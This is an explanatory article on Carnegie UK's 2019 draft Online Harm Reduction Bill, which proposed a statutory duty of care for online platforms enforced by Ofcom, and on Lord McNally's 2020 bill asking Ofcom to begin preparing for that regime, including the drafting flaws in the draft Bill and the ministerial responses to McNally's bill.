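# Carnegie UK's draft Online Harm Reduction Bill and Lord McNally's private member's bill

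## The duty-of-care proposal and the delay in government legislation, 2018 to December 2019

The charity Carnegie UK, then called the Carnegie UK Trust, published its draft Online Harm Reduction Bill in December 2019. The bill would have placed a legal duty on companies that run online platforms to take reasonable steps to protect people from foreseeable harm. Ofcom, the UK regulator of broadcasting and telecoms, would have enforced the duty. On 14 January 2020 Lord McNally, a Liberal Democrat peer, introduced a much shorter bill in the House of Lords, the Online Harms Reduction Regulator (Report) Bill, which he had prepared with Carnegie UK. It was meant to have Ofcom start preparing for the main law while the government was still working it out. Neither bill became law, and Parliament passed the government's own Online Safety Act in 2023.

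Both bills grew out of work by Lorna Woods, professor of internet law at the University of Essex, and William Perrin, a former senior civil servant who had been closely involved in creating Ofcom. Woods and Perrin (2019), in *Online harm reduction*, trace the project to a feeling that regulators had done little in response to repeated reports of harm on social media. A government consultation paper of October 2017 had listed the harms without settling on remedies. In January 2018 they offered to write a series of unpaid blog posts for Carnegie UK, a charity founded in 1913 by the industrialist Andrew Carnegie to improve the well-being of people in Britain and Ireland. The charity published the posts and later paid the university for some of Woods's time. Maeve Walsh, a Carnegie UK associate, joined them in autumn 2018, and by April 2019 Perrin was one of the charity's trustees.

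### The workplace-safety model

In the common law, a duty of care is part of the law of negligence. A claimant must show that the defendant owed them a duty, fell short of reasonable care and so caused damage that was not too remote. These requirements suit online harm poorly because courts rarely hold a defendant liable for what third parties do and are reluctant to compensate mental injury short of a recognised psychiatric illness. Parliament can avoid both problems by writing the duty into an Act. A regulator can then assess whether a company took enough care overall, without anyone having to prove that its lapse injured a particular person.

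Woods and Perrin modelled their duty of care on the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, which covers almost every employer in the country. Its main duty, set out in a single sentence, requires employers to ensure the health, safety and welfare of their employees "so far as is reasonably practicable". That phrase allows an employer to leave out a precaution whose cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. The Act otherwise mostly leaves employers to assess their own risks and choose their own measures. The regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, can approve codes, order improvements, prohibit dangerous activities and, as a last resort, prosecute.

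Woods and Perrin favoured a duty of care because such a law does not have to foresee every hazard. They argued that duties of this kind work in places where too many different things happen for anyone to write a rule for each, and that the 1974 Act still worked well after 45 years because a competent regulator had kept its application up to date. They also liked that a company would have to pay for reducing the harm its own service produced.

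They borrowed a second duty from the same Act, to protect people who are not employees but whom the business may affect. Online, such a person might be a woman whose intimate images someone posts on a service she has never joined. Their suggested wording therefore covered both users and non-users, with somewhat weaker protection for non-users.

The analogy works better for the form of the duty than for its content. People seldom dispute what counts as an injury in a factory, but Woods and Perrin's list of harms for online services ran from harassment to emotional harm and harm to democracy. They accepted that most research on social media could at best show a correlation with harm, not a cause. They therefore relied on a version of the precautionary principle that a UK government group on risk had developed after the public health controversies of the 1990s. It allows regulators to act where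 there is good reason to believe harm may occur, even though the science is unsettled. This is a reasonable argument for starting to regulate, but it gives companies much less help in deciding which lawful but unpleasant speech they must act on. Some free-speech campaigners never accepted the model. David Babbs of the campaign group Clean up the Internet, who supported legislation, acknowledged "legitimate criticism" of how many ways one could apply a duty of care. Babbs (2020), in *A round-up of developments relevant to the UK Online Harms agenda*, names Article 19, a freedom-of-expression organisation, among those who thought it the wrong tool.

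### Design choices instead of single posts

Woods and Perrin answered the free-speech objection partly by keeping the regulator away from individual posts. They compared a social network to an office, a bar or a theme park, a place that a company owns and the public uses. What happens on the network depends heavily on the company's decisions about its software, its terms of service and the staff who enforce them. They drew on the American legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, who had argued in 1999 that computer code shapes what people can do online much as architecture does in a building. If a design nudges people towards certain behaviour, it is fair to ask the designer to consider the foreseeable risks.

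Broadcasting regulators assess individual items of content, and Woods and Perrin also doubted that this would be practical at the scale of social media. Arguments about whether a platform is a "publisher" immediately raised the question of liability for each post, and EU law then gave hosting companies considerable protection from such liability.

In *How would a social media harm regulator work?*, Perrin and Woods (2018) proposed that the regulator draw up a template for measuring harm and consult on it. Each company would use the template to measure harm on its own service, publish the results, and set out its immediate actions, its later plans and the effect it expected. After an interval, the company would measure again. If harm had risen or stayed level, it would have to produce a new plan, and the regulator might conclude that the company was failing in its duty. Fines could reach €20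 million or 4% of annual global turnover, whichever was higher.

The proposal originally covered only services with more than about a million users and left out most messaging. In a January 2019 revision, *Internet Harm Reduction*, Woods and Perrin (2019) dropped the size threshold, partly because people they consulted had pointed out that children could come to terrible harm on small networks. They noted that even the smallest sandwich shop has to follow food hygiene rules. They also added messaging services that allow large or public groups. In response to concerns that the wider scope would crush start-ups, they relied on proportionality, meaning that the regulator would expect less of a small firm than of a large one facing the same risk.

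The April 2019 paper combined these proposals and recommended Ofcom as regulator, because a new body would take years to set up and Ofcom had experience of digital issues and of dealing with multinational companies. Under its proposals, individuals could not sue for breach of the duty or complain to Ofcom, but designated organisations could bring a "super-complaint" about a widespread failing.

Woods and Perrin thought the legislation could be short, speculating that "six sections totalling thirty clauses might do it". They seem to have used "clauses" to mean the subdivisions of a section, since they counted the Defective Premises Act 1972 as seven sections and 28 clauses. The Communications Act 2003, by comparison, has 411 sections. They expected definitions to take up the most room. By December the draft Bill had about 60 clauses. The April paper also mentioned that a backbench MP or a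 peer could introduce a bill if the government did not.

### The White Paper and its differences from the Carnegie UK model

In early 2019, the Commons Science and Technology Committee and the Lords Communications Committee both endorsed a statutory duty of care, as did the Labour Party and the children's charity NSPCC. The Commons committee wanted Ofcom to be the regulator by October 2019.

In April 2019 the Home Office and the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) published the government's Online Harms White Paper, a statement of proposed policy. "Online harms" was the government's term for the illegal or damaging effects of online services. The paper proposed a duty of care on companies towards their users, enforced by an independent regulator. In its *written evidence (DAD0087)*, sent to a parliamentary committee in December 2019, Carnegie UK Trust called this a "variant"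 of its own model.

The White Paper and Carnegie UK differed over codes of practice, the guidance on how a company can meet its duty. The White Paper proposed that the regulator write them, largely harm by harm, with the Home Secretary approving those on terrorism and child sexual abuse. Carnegie UK wanted Ofcom to approve codes that were mostly about general features of a service, such as risk assessment or complaints handling, and was content for it to adopt a code written by another body. They also differed on which harms to cover. Woods and Perrin had wanted a broad duty, with a non-exclusive list from Parliament to guide the regulator, and their list included economic harm and harm to the courts. The White Paper had its own table of harms and excluded some categories, such as harms from breaches of data protection law.

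The third difference, which mattered most for the timetable, was that the White Paper did not choose a regulator. It consulted on whether Ofcom should take on the work, and in October 2019 HuffPost's *Government Confirms Plans To Fine Or Block Tech Companies* still described the regulator as "yet to be named". Until ministers decided, no organisation had a clear reason to hire staff or begin work on codes.

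### Two Queen's Speeches

In the Queen's Speech of 14 October 2019, which listed the laws planned for the new session of Parliament, the government promised only to "continue to develop proposals to improve internet safety". It made a firmer commitment in the accompanying notes, the *Queen’s Speech Lobby Pack 2019* (2019), to publish draft legislation for pre-legislative scrutiny, in which a committee examines a draft before the formal bill is introduced. Lord McNally welcomed this promise in the Lords debate on 22 October, according to Parallel Parliament's *Queen’s Speech Debate* (2019).

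After the election on 12 December, the new government's Queen's Speech of 19 December kept the intention to legislate but dropped the promise of pre-legislative scrutiny, as Babbs (2019) noted the same day in *Online Harms Legislation in Queen's Speech (again)*. Skipping the draft stage could have produced a full bill sooner, but the notes to the speech gave no dates. A House of Commons Library briefing, *Social media*, reported only that the government was analysing consultation responses and would then prepare legislation. *The Times* reported in late December that ministers would publish their plans within a month and name Ofcom as the regulator. On 9 January Clement-Jones (2020), a Liberal Democrat peer, was still asking in *Queen's Speech Debate* whether a draft bill would appear and whether Ofcom would be the regulator. Babbs recorded that January passed without an announcement.

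Carnegie UK had started drafting before the December speech. Its evidence, written before the election, already mentions both the long draft and a four-clause companion requiring the government to appoint a regulator to make preparations. Carnegie UK blamed the delay on "events and their turbulent wake" and feared that at the current pace no regime would operate until 2023. The speech gave Carnegie UK and its allies in Parliament more reason to press on with texts they already largely had.

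### How a bill passes, and the precedent of 2002

A draft bill published by a charity has no legal standing. To become law, a bill needs a member of one House to introduce it and both Houses to agree to it. The Institute for Government's *The legislative process in parliament* lists five stages in each House: first reading, second reading, committee stage, report stage and third reading. First reading is a formality. For the bill that created Ofcom, it takes up a few lines in Hansard's *HL Deb 12 July 2001 vol 626 c1180* (2001), in which a peer states the bill's purpose and the House agrees to the motion. The House first debates the principle of the bill at second reading, considers amendments at committee and report stages, and holds its last vote at third reading. Royal assent then turns the text agreed by both Houses into an Act.

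All this has to happen before the parliamentary session ends. Government bills can sometimes carry over into the next session; other unfinished bills lapse.

A private member's bill is introduced by an MP or peer who is not a minister, and most run out of time. Of the 2,516 introduced between the 2010–12 and 2023–24 sessions, 110 became law, according to the Institute for Government, and only five of those had started in the Lords. A peer's bill has no fixed time for debate. If it passes the Lords, a backbench MP must adopt it before it can progress in the Commons, according to the Hansard Society. In the 2019–21 session, when Lord McNally introduced his bill, seven of 192 private members' bills received royal assent, according to PoliticsHome. Many sponsors use such bills mainly to make ministers state a position.

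Lord McNally's bill was also a paving bill, a short measure that lets a public body prepare for a larger law Parliament has not yet passed. Ofcom began this way. A White Paper of December 2000 proposed giving the work of five communications regulators to one body, but the main legislation was still a long way off. Ministers therefore brought in a separate bill, which became law on 19 March 2002. The official notes to the *Office of Communications Act 2002* (2002) describe seven sections that set up Ofcom only to prepare for functions it might receive later. It had no power to regulate anyone. The existing regulators had to help it, and ministers could wind it up if the government abandoned the wider plan. The Communications Act gave Ofcom its main powers in July 2003, and Ofcom took over from the existing regulators at the end of that December.

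In the Commons debate recorded in Hansard's *HC Deb 14 January 2002 vol 378 cc54-119* (2002), Tim Yeo, for the Conservative opposition, complained that ministers would appoint Ofcom's members before anyone knew what the body would do. David Cameron, then a backbencher, asked whether the bill was "an empty shell". The minister, Douglas Alexander, replied that the bill kept up momentum behind a widely supported plan and left Parliament free to settle the details later.

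The 2002 paving bill was a fairly close precedent for 2020. Both times there was a White Paper but no draft of the main bill yet. Preparing would be easier the second time, because Ofcom already had staff and offices and there were no regulators to merge. But Lord McNally's political position was much weaker. The government had introduced the 2002 bill itself and could find time for it in both Houses, whereas he would depend on ministers who had not yet said publicly that they wanted Ofcom to be the regulator.

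## What the draft Online Harm Reduction Bill of December 2019 said

Carnegie UK published the draft Bill on 18 December 2019, six days after the general election and one day before the new government's Queen's Speech. It came with an open letter to Nicky Morgan, who was returning as Secretary of State at DCMS. In *Letter to DCMS Secretary of State Introducing a Draft Online Harm Reduction Bill*, Perrin, Woods and Walsh (2019) told Morgan that there was no more time to waste and that they had written a bill "in the absence of further thinking from the government". They hoped it would help her officials with the draft legislation promised in October. They also argued on commercial grounds that Britain had a chance to write rules its trading partners might follow, because other countries were still debating how to regulate platforms.

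The letter listed four supporters: the NSPCC, the children's digital rights charity 5Rights Foundation, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (which studies extremism) and the Royal Society for Public Health. It said only that they supported "this approach", but the press release, Carnegie UK Trust's *New DCMS Secretary Of State Urged To Protect Children On Social Media* (2019), described them as endorsing the bill itself. It is therefore unclear how closely the four organisations had studied the clauses.

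Woods, Perrin and Walsh wanted to prove that a duty of care could fit into a short law. Carnegie UK Trust's *Draft Online Harm Reduction Bill*, which they published with explanatory notes, has 20 sections and, by their count, some 60 clauses, about twice the earlier guess of thirty. They kept it short mainly by amending the Communications Act 2003, so that powers Ofcom already used for broadcasting and telecoms would extend to online platforms. For enforcement, they copied much of the Data Protection Act 2018, which most platform companies already knew. The draft is brief, but readers need to consult several other Acts to understand what it does.

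### The duty and the companies it covered

Under the duty of care in section 2, every operator of an online platform would have had to ensure, "so far as is reasonably practicable", that its users were "free from harm arising from the service's operation or use". It would also have had to run the service so that people who did not use it were "not appreciably harmed".

Both halves follow the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*, but the Act protects people outside the workforce from exposure to risks, whereas the draft Bill protected non-users from harm itself. An employer who leaves an open pit beside a public path breaks the 1974 Act even if nobody falls in. Under the draft Bill's wording, a regulator relying only on the duty to non-users might have had to wait until someone was harmed.

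The section then listed five kinds of harm to which the duty extended "in particular":

- harm related to national security and terrorism;
- the stirring up of hatred, and hate speech, including hatred on the basis of sex;
- harm to consumers and companies, such as fraud, scams and intellectual property crime;
- threats to democracy;
- harm to the health, safety and well-being of under-18s and vulnerable people.

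The draft bill's list of harms was open-ended and wider than the White Paper's, which had left out misogyny and harm to consumers. Carnegie UK chose categories that seemed to match the grounds on which the European Convention on Human Rights lets states restrict speech. Operators would also have had to consider the Human Rights Act's limits on interfering with people's rights.

The rest of section 2 set out how an operator would meet the duty. The operator would assess the risks of its service, or of any part of it, with particular attention to children and vulnerable people, and normally keep the assessment for at least three years. It would take "appropriate technical and organisational measures" to reduce those risks and limit harm that had already occurred. It would also test the service where necessary, keep its safeguards up to date, and be open with Ofcom and the public about how it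 operated and what risks arose.

The standard for risk assessments, "suitable and sufficient", comes from workplace safety regulations of 1999. The wording on technical and organisational measures comes from section 56 of the Data Protection Act. That section concerns law enforcement bodies, but the drafters adapted its general idea, that an organisation should build privacy into a system from the start, into "safety by design". Because Ofcom could enforce the whole of section 2, it could apparently have acted against a company that had never assessed an obvious risk, without first showing that anyone had been harmed.

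The testing requirement copies section 6 of the 1974 Act almost word for word. Section 6 applies to anyone who designs, makes, imports or supplies articles for use at work. In the notes, Carnegie UK Trust quotes a ministerial answer to Lord Stevenson confirming that this duty "applies to artificial intelligence and machine learning software". The full answer, in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Work and Pensions*, adds that the Act does not specify how to test such software. The designer or supplier has to develop tests good enough to show that the product is safe.

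This is close to what the draft Bill would have required of platforms, and it shows that the government thought a general safety duty could cover something as intangible as software. But the answer concerned only software for use at work, and it is a minister's view of the law rather than a court ruling. Details were still unsettled years later, and the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces the 1974 Act, planned new guidance for 2026/27 on how safety regulation applies to AI.

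Section 3 defined the services that owed the duty. A service was covered if one of its principal purposes or essential functions was to organise and display content provided by its users, to the public or to a selected audience. Users did not need to have created the content. There was no size threshold, and a foreign company was covered if it served users in the United Kingdom. The draft was meant to exclude one-to-one telephone calls.

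The draft bill also exempted newspapers, broadcasters and other edited media, which already had their own rules. The exemption applied if the provider had "editorial responsibility" for the content or "editorial control" over it, terms that the drafters took from broadcasting law and an earlier bill on social media. In their view, a company exercises editorial control when it selects material before publication, but not when it removes posts afterwards or ranks or recommends them. If ranking and recommending had counted, a platform could have escaped the duty by arguing that its recommendation software made it an editor.

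### Ofcom's duties and the eight codes

Section 4 of the draft Bill would have added "the reduction of online harms" to the things that Ofcom must secure under the *Communications Act 2003*. The Human Rights Act and the Equality Act already bound Ofcom as a public body. The draft Bill would also have required it to pay particular regard to the United Nations conventions on children, on discrimination against women and on disabled people, and to report to Parliament each year on how it had balanced these duties.

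The same section barred Ofcom, as EU law then did, from requiring platforms to carry out "general monitoring of their services". Ofcom could have told a company to change a risky recommendation system, but not to check everything its users posted.

Section 5 required eight codes of practice. Six were about how a service runs:

- risk assessment;
- transparency;
- risk factors in design;
- the ways people discover and navigate content;
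- how users can protect themselves;
- the disclosure of breaches and the handling of complaints.

The other two dealt with child sexual exploitation and abuse, and with national security. Carnegie UK made these exceptions because the harm was so severe, and because companies would have to act quickly and work with the police.

Ofcom could write a code or approve someone else's. Carnegie UK thought the Internet Watch Foundation's existing work on removing child sexual abuse images was a strong candidate for approval. Before approving any code, Ofcom would publish a draft, normally allow at least a month for comments, and consult operators, users and others the services might affect. Ministers would receive a copy but could not impose their own text. If Ofcom chose to send a code to Parliament through the Secretary of State, either House could reject it within 40 days.

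A company could depart from a code if it met the duty in another way, although Ofcom would consider whether it had followed the code when setting a penalty. The duty would have applied as soon as the Act came into force, even if the codes, which can take years to write, were not ready. This could have left companies unsure at first how to comply, and Carnegie UK suggested that Ofcom prepare draft codes beforehand, possibly under a paving bill.

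Sections 16 to 20 added the new work to Ofcom's existing functions. Ofcom could charge platforms fees, though Carnegie UK had no estimate of the cost and assumed that public money would be needed at first. Ofcom would set up one advisory board on harms and another on design and technology, research people's experience of online services, and work with regulators abroad. In Britain it would cooperate with 14 named bodies or groups of bodies, including the Information Commissioner and the Chief Medical Officers.

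### From complaint to penalty

The Communications Act had no procedure that the drafters could easily adapt for enforcing a duty of care, but it gave Ofcom strong powers to demand information, which section 6 of the draft bill extended to cover platforms. For most of the later provisions, the drafters adapted the *Data Protection Act 2018*, replacing the Information Commissioner with Ofcom and personal data with user-generated content.

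Under section 7, Ofcom could serve an "assessment notice" requiring a company to let it check whether the company was meeting its duty. Officials could enter premises, inspect documents and equipment, watch the company's systems process content, and interview willing staff. Section 9 protected confidential legal advice, and section 10 made it an offence to destroy or falsify material to keep it from Ofcom. Section 15 was meant to let Ofcom seek search warrants under the Wireless Telegraphy Act 2006.

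Section 8 provided for super-complaints, under the name "super assessment process". A body designated by Ofcom could complain that a platform was causing significant harm, and Ofcom would have 90 days to publish a response saying whether it would act and why. The deadline and much of the wording match section 11 of the *Enterprise Act 2002*, which let consumer groups complain about markets that were working badly.

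If Ofcom found a failure, section 11 let it issue an enforcement notice telling the company to take or stop taking certain steps. An appeal would suspend the notice unless Ofcom declared the matter urgent, in which case the company would have at least 24 hours to comply. For most kinds of failure, the Data Protection Act allows the Information Commissioner to impose only requirements she considers appropriate for remedying the failure. The draft bill left out that limit, so companies would have had to rely on Ofcom's general duty to act proportionately.

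Under section 12, Ofcom could fine a company for breaching the duty, even if Ofcom had not yet issued an enforcement notice. It would have to consider 13 factors, most of them from the penalty provisions of the *Data Protection Act 2018*. The drafters added the harm caused, the design of the service and the tools it gave users. They dropped one of the Act's factors, whether the failure was intentional or negligent, though Ofcom could still have weighed that as aggravating or mitigating.

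The maximum fine was £20 million or 4% of annual worldwide turnover, whichever was higher. The Data Protection Act uses the same figures, but in euros. A company with a turnover of £5 billion could have been fined up to £200 million. For companies with a turnover below £500 million, the maximum would have been £20 million, which is a larger share of turnover the smaller the company. It would have been nearly 7% for a company with a turnover of £300 million. A very small platform would have depended on Ofcom's duty to consider whether a penalty was proportionate for protection from an excessive fine.

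Section 13 let Ofcom, as a last resort, order internet service providers to block access, but only if the company had breached its duty in a way that risked serious harm and was failing to comply with an enforcement notice in good time. Section 14 allowed appeals against Ofcom's decisions.

### A worked example: autoplay and self-harm videos

Suppose a video service is popular with teenagers. When one video ends, the service's software starts another, chosen to keep the viewer watching. A 14-year-old who begins with a video about feeling lonely may be watching clips that encourage self-harm an hour later.

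The service shows videos that its users upload and does not select them before publication, so it falls under section 3. Under section 2 it must assess autoplay as an element of the service, with particular attention to under-18s. The company could set up test accounts as teenagers and record how often and how quickly autoplay leads to self-harm videos. If this happens regularly, the company needs to reduce the risk, perhaps by turning autoplay off for teenagers or keeping such videos out of the queue. Both measures would probably be reasonably practicable, since neither requires anyone to watch every upload. The company should then repeat the test to see whether the change has worked.

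In the notes, Carnegie UK Trust names autoplay as a feature that Ofcom's code on discovery and navigation would address, because it turns a service "from pull to push". Viewers receive the next video unless they stop it, instead of picking each one.

Suppose the company does nothing because autoplay increases its advertising income. A children's charity that Ofcom has designated makes a super-complaint, and within 90 days Ofcom announces an investigation. It demands the company's figures on what teenagers watch and serves an assessment notice. Its staff observe the recommendation system, read the results of the company's internal experiments and interview engineers who agree to talk. They find that the company knew about the problem and had tested a fix that worked.

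Ofcom can then order the company to switch off autoplay for users under 18. It probably could not order the company to examine every video for self-harm content, because that would amount to general monitoring. An appeal suspends the order unless Ofcom explains why it is urgent. Ofcom can also fine the company for the original breach, up to £20 million if its turnover is £300 million and up to £200 million if its turnover is £5 billion. The company's early knowledge would count against it, as would the advertising income it earned from the delay. If the company still refuses to comply and teenagers remain at risk of serious harm, Ofcom can turn to blocking.

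Ofcom has to show that autoplay posed a real risk to children and that the company could reasonably have reduced that risk. It does not have to prove that autoplay caused a particular child to self-harm, which would be extremely difficult.

### Faults in the drafting

In the final step of that example, Ofcom could not have blocked anything unless ministers revived a provision they had just abandoned. Section 13 worked by amending section 23 of the *Digital Economy Act 2017* (2017), which was written to let a regulator block pornography sites that did not check their users' ages. PoliticsHome's *Ministers shelve controversial 'porn block' plans after series of delays* reported that Morgan herself had announced, two months before the letter, that the government would not commence that part of the Act and would pursue its aims through the online harms plans instead. Ministers had already designated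 the film classification board as regulator in February 2018, and BBFC (2019) stated that it had "all systems in place". Section 23 never came into force, and the official text of the Act still marked it as "prospective" when the Online Safety Act removed it in October 2023.

The amendment was also badly worded. Section 23 requires internet providers to block "offending material". The draft Bill expanded the definition of that material to include any operator in breach of its duty, which, read literally, meant that providers had to block a company.

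The appeals clause had a similar problem. Carnegie UK wanted appeals to follow judicial review principles, to stop rich companies tying Ofcom up in litigation. Under those principles, a tribunal decides whether a decision was lawful and fair, not whether it would have made the same one. But the *Communications Act 2003* applies that test only to certain listed kinds of decision, and a fuller review of the merits to others. The draft Bill created a new kind of decision without adding it to either list, so companies could have argued about which test applied before they reached the substance of an appeal.

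The drafters left other gaps where they shortened the texts they borrowed. Two sections relied on an "information notice", which comes from the Data Protection Act and which the draft Bill never created. The offence of destroying evidence had no penalty. The data protection regime requires the regulator to warn a company before fining it and sets out how to collect the money, but the draft Bill did neither. The drafters promised in their notes to lift a cap on certain fines, but section 15 did not do so. They also wrote that ministers would be consulted on the codes, but section 5 only gave ministers a copy.

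A double negative made the draft bill's definition of a platform too broad. A service qualified if it was not under editorial control "or is not a one-to-one telephony service". A newspaper's website is not a telephone service, so the definition, read literally, covered it even though it was meant to be excluded. Even with that corrected, it would have been unclear whether the bill covered readers' comments on news sites. Carnegie UK meant to leave them out, but many sites moderate comments only after publication, which Carnegie UK itself said was not editorial control.

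Some mistakes were drafting slips. One item in the list of things to consider when issuing codes stops after the word "relevant" because a stray line break made the rest, "Regulators in the United Kingdom or abroad", a separate item. A reference to enforcement notices in section 11 should point to the penalties in section 12. The quota for industry members on the harms board was "no more than at least one-third of members but fewer than half", which sets a maximum and a minimum at once. The notes show that the drafters wanted industry members to be a minority.

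A professional drafter could have fixed nearly all of this without changing the policy, but the treatment of harm would have been harder. Users had to be "free from harm" but other people only "not appreciably harmed", so as written even trivial harm to a user counted. Companies would not have had to act on every minor upset, because they only had to do what was reasonably practicable. But that limit governs only how much they must do about a harm, so it would not have changed what counted as harm.

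The draft Bill never defined "harm", although section 8 refers to significant harm "within the meaning of this Act". The five listed categories settle some cases, including the teenager in the example, but not whether an adult suffers harm from a cruel joke or a misleading but lawful article about diet. Foreseeability does not help much either, because it appears only in the opening statement of purpose and not in the duty. A tight definition would have undermined the broad duty that Carnegie UK wanted. Without one, Ofcom and the companies, not Parliament, would have decided which lawful speech was harmful enough to require action. Free-speech critics were most likely to attack the Bill on this point.

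## Lord McNally's bill to make Ofcom start preparing, January 2020 to 2021

While finishing the draft Bill, Carnegie UK also helped Lord McNally prepare a much shorter one. McNally had led the Liberal Democrats in the Lords for nine years and served as minister for data protection from 2010 to 2013. Before that, he had sat on Lord Puttnam's committee, which examined the draft of the Communications Act 2003, the law that gave Ofcom its main powers.

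The Puttnam committee had deliberately left internet regulation alone. In June 2019 McNally recalled that people at the time of the committee had seen the web as "a free good and a boon to mankind", according to a collection of his speeches in Parallel Parliament's *BBC and Public Service Broadcasting* (2020). Ten years after the committee, he said, the argument was that the big internet companies had grown too global and powerful for any one country to control. He thought the public had since lost patience with both views.

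In a Lords debate on 11 July 2019, he proposed that Ofcom, the Information Commissioner's Office and the Electoral Commission start "doing the groundwork for the regulator that this legislation will create" before Parliament legislated. He warned peers to "beware of slippage", because a new prime minister would take office within two weeks and the internet companies were powerful lobbyists. In October, when ministers abandoned age checks for pornography sites, he complained that they had put off protection for children by at least three years.

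The December Queen's Speech convinced Lord McNally that the wider plan was slipping too. In Carnegie UK's *Lord McNally Statement on Private Members Bill* (2019), published on 23 December, he objected that the government no longer mentioned a draft bill, which he thought Parliament needed to get the details right. He wanted to "keep up a momentum I fear may be lost" and give people something definite to debate.

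### Why Ofcom needed to start early

Carnegie UK also wanted a paving bill so that Ofcom would have authority to begin work before the main bill reached Parliament. Parliament would want to see at least drafts of the codes of practice before agreeing to the regime, and Carnegie UK believed that only Ofcom could supply them.

In its notes to the draft Bill, Carnegie UK Trust also suggested a way to do this without legislation. If Ofcom thought its existing powers were enough, it could exchange letters with the Secretary of State and proceed by agreement. This would have been quicker, and ministers could have done it at any time, but Parliament would have had less chance to examine it.

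McNally later told the Lords that Ofcom had "neither the funds nor the mandate" for the preparatory work. If he was right, letters alone would not have been enough. He did not say which legal power Ofcom lacked, and Carnegie UK had left that question to Ofcom.

### What the bill would have required

The bill's formal purpose was "to assign certain functions to Ofcom in relation to online harms regulation", as UK Parliament's *Online Harms Reduction Regulator (Report) Bill [HL]* (2020) records. Ofcom's main function would have been to write a report. According to SCL's *This week's Techlaw News Round-Up* (2020), from a British society for technology lawyers, Ofcom would have had to publish recommendations for introducing an online harms regulator.

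Those recommendations had to include a duty of care on companies operating online platforms in the UK. The duty would have protected users and non-users in much the same terms as the draft Bill, but only from reasonably foreseeable harms.

Carnegie UK's *Online Harms Reduction Regulator (Report) Bill Introduced in House of Lords* (2020), published the day after the bill's introduction, describes the bill as offering a first version of the main definitions for Parliament to debate, including which companies the regime would cover and which harms it should reduce. The bill aimed to exclude media that already had a regulator. Ofcom would begin preparing and report to Parliament, and the Secretary of State would then have to bring forward a draft bill based on Ofcom's work.

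Ofcom would probably have started by consulting companies, campaigners and victims about how the duty should work. It would then have reported to Parliament, and DCMS would have used the report to write the draft bill. MPs and peers could then have examined the draft knowing what Ofcom expected to ask of companies. Under the government's timetable, they might have had to approve the framework before learning those details.

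Accounts of the bill differ on who would have told Ofcom to begin. In its December announcement, Carnegie UK wrote that the Secretary of State would have to instruct Ofcom to become the "interim Online Harms Regulator". Maeve Walsh similarly wrote in the International Institute of Communications' *Will 2020 Be the Year Regulation Catches Up With Social Media?* (2020) that the government would have to appoint Ofcom, which would start consulting on codes. But in the January account the bill itself makes Ofcom begin work, and both the SCL summary and the official title fit that version.

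The most likely explanation is that the drafters changed the mechanism shortly before the bill's introduction. Walsh's article appeared on 16 January but still referred to the introduction as a future event, so she may have been describing an earlier text. If the bill had passed, the change would have mattered because a minister could have delayed issuing an instruction, whereas Ofcom could have acted on a duty in the Act as soon as the Act came into force.

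### How it differed from the draft Bill

The McNally Bill would have had Ofcom recommend a duty of care but, unlike the draft Bill, would not have required platforms to do anything. A platform that ignored the duty would have faced no penalty until Parliament passed another Act.

The McNally Bill also changed the wording of the duty slightly. If the SCL summary follows the text closely, the bill moved foreseeability from the statement of purpose into the duty itself, which would have protected companies from blame for harms nobody could have expected. It also apparently dropped the word "appreciably", which had weakened the protection for non-users. Neither change settled what counted as harm, but Ofcom could have worked on that question in its report.

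Carnegie UK explained that the McNally Bill was "slightly different" from the earlier draft because it had to follow the rules for bills of this kind, but did not say which rules. The main obstacle was probably the rules on money. In the Commons, only a minister can move the motions that authorise new public spending or charges, and the draft Bill relied on public money at first and on fees from platforms later. A bill asking for a report avoided most of this problem, but it also meant that McNally could do more about Ofcom's lack of a mandate than about its lack of funds.

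One reasonable objection to starting so early was that ministers had not decided which harms the law would cover, so Ofcom might have spent months preparing for a regime that they then changed. The McNally Bill addressed this by giving Ofcom a duty and a scope to work from, but these were Carnegie UK's preferences, not the government's. The bill would also have tied the Secretary of State's draft to Ofcom's conclusions. Ministers raised neither objection in their replies to McNally, though both would have given them reason to prefer their own bill.

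### Ministers' replies in January and February 2020

The bill had its first reading on 14 January 2020. Hansard (2020) lists it as the first of five Lords bills in a row. The House had not set a date for the second reading.

McNally got his first ministerial answer nine days later, during questions about digital inclusion. He asked Nicky Morgan, who had joined the Lords as Baroness Morgan of Cotes and remained Secretary of State at DCMS, to support his paving bill, and said he hoped she would stay long enough to see the work through. Morgan said she had been interested to read about the bill, but the government intended to develop its own legislation. She added that "while I might not support his Bill", they could still "make common cause" on the issue.

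This polite refusal did not address McNally's main point. He had asked for Ofcom to start preparing while ministers worked on their legislation, so their work on it was no reason for Ofcom to wait.

On 12 February the government published its initial response to the White Paper consultation and said it was "minded to appoint Ofcom" as the online harms regulator, meaning that it provisionally intended to do so. On the same day it appointed Ofcom to regulate video-sharing platforms under an EU directive on audiovisual media, a role it called a "stepping stone" to the full regime. It promised a complete response in the spring, and voluntary interim codes from the Home Office on terrorism and child sexual abuse.

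Baroness Barran, a junior DCMS minister, took questions on the announcement in the Lords the next day (Parallel Parliament, 2020). Lord Griffiths, for Labour, worried that Ofcom was taking on too many responsibilities. He said he had heard it suggested more than once that another regulator might serve an "apprenticeship" with Ofcom and later separate from it. Barran replied that ministers had made no final decision, that officials were studying how Ofcom's role would work in practice, and that there was a clear commitment to provide the resources. She referred to Morgan as the "former Secretary of State", since Morgan had left office three weeks after McNally's remark about comebacks.

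McNally welcomed the choice of Ofcom but feared that in three or six months a minister would be apologising because Ofcom had been unable to prepare. He again urged the government to adopt his bill, which he said "any Government might have brought forward anyway". He also opposed MPs' calls for pre-legislative scrutiny as a waste of time, and suggested that the Commons and Lords committees already covering the subject take the first look at Ofcom's work. This was hard to reconcile with his complaint in December about the missing draft bill, and with his own bill, which required one. He may have decided that separate scrutiny was no longer worth the delay once Ofcom had been chosen.

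Barran told him that they shared many objectives and that her officials had found talking to him "very helpful". She did not say whether the government would adopt the bill or whether Ofcom had the mandate it needed.

The bill probably had little to do with the choice of Ofcom. Just after Christmas, *The Times* had reported that ministers would name Ofcom. This was only days after Carnegie UK announced the bill and more than two weeks before its introduction. Walsh's article already treated Ofcom as "an identified regulator". Carnegie UK had been publicly recommending Ofcom since April 2019, and if it influenced the decision, it more likely did so through those recommendations than through the bill. The bill got McNally two ministerial replies on the record, but neither included a commitment on early preparation.

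### The end of the bill

The response due in spring was late. In May 2020 Caroline Dinenage, the minister for digital and culture, told the Commons Home Affairs Committee that it would appear "later this year". She could not promise that ministers would introduce a bill before the parliamentary session ended.

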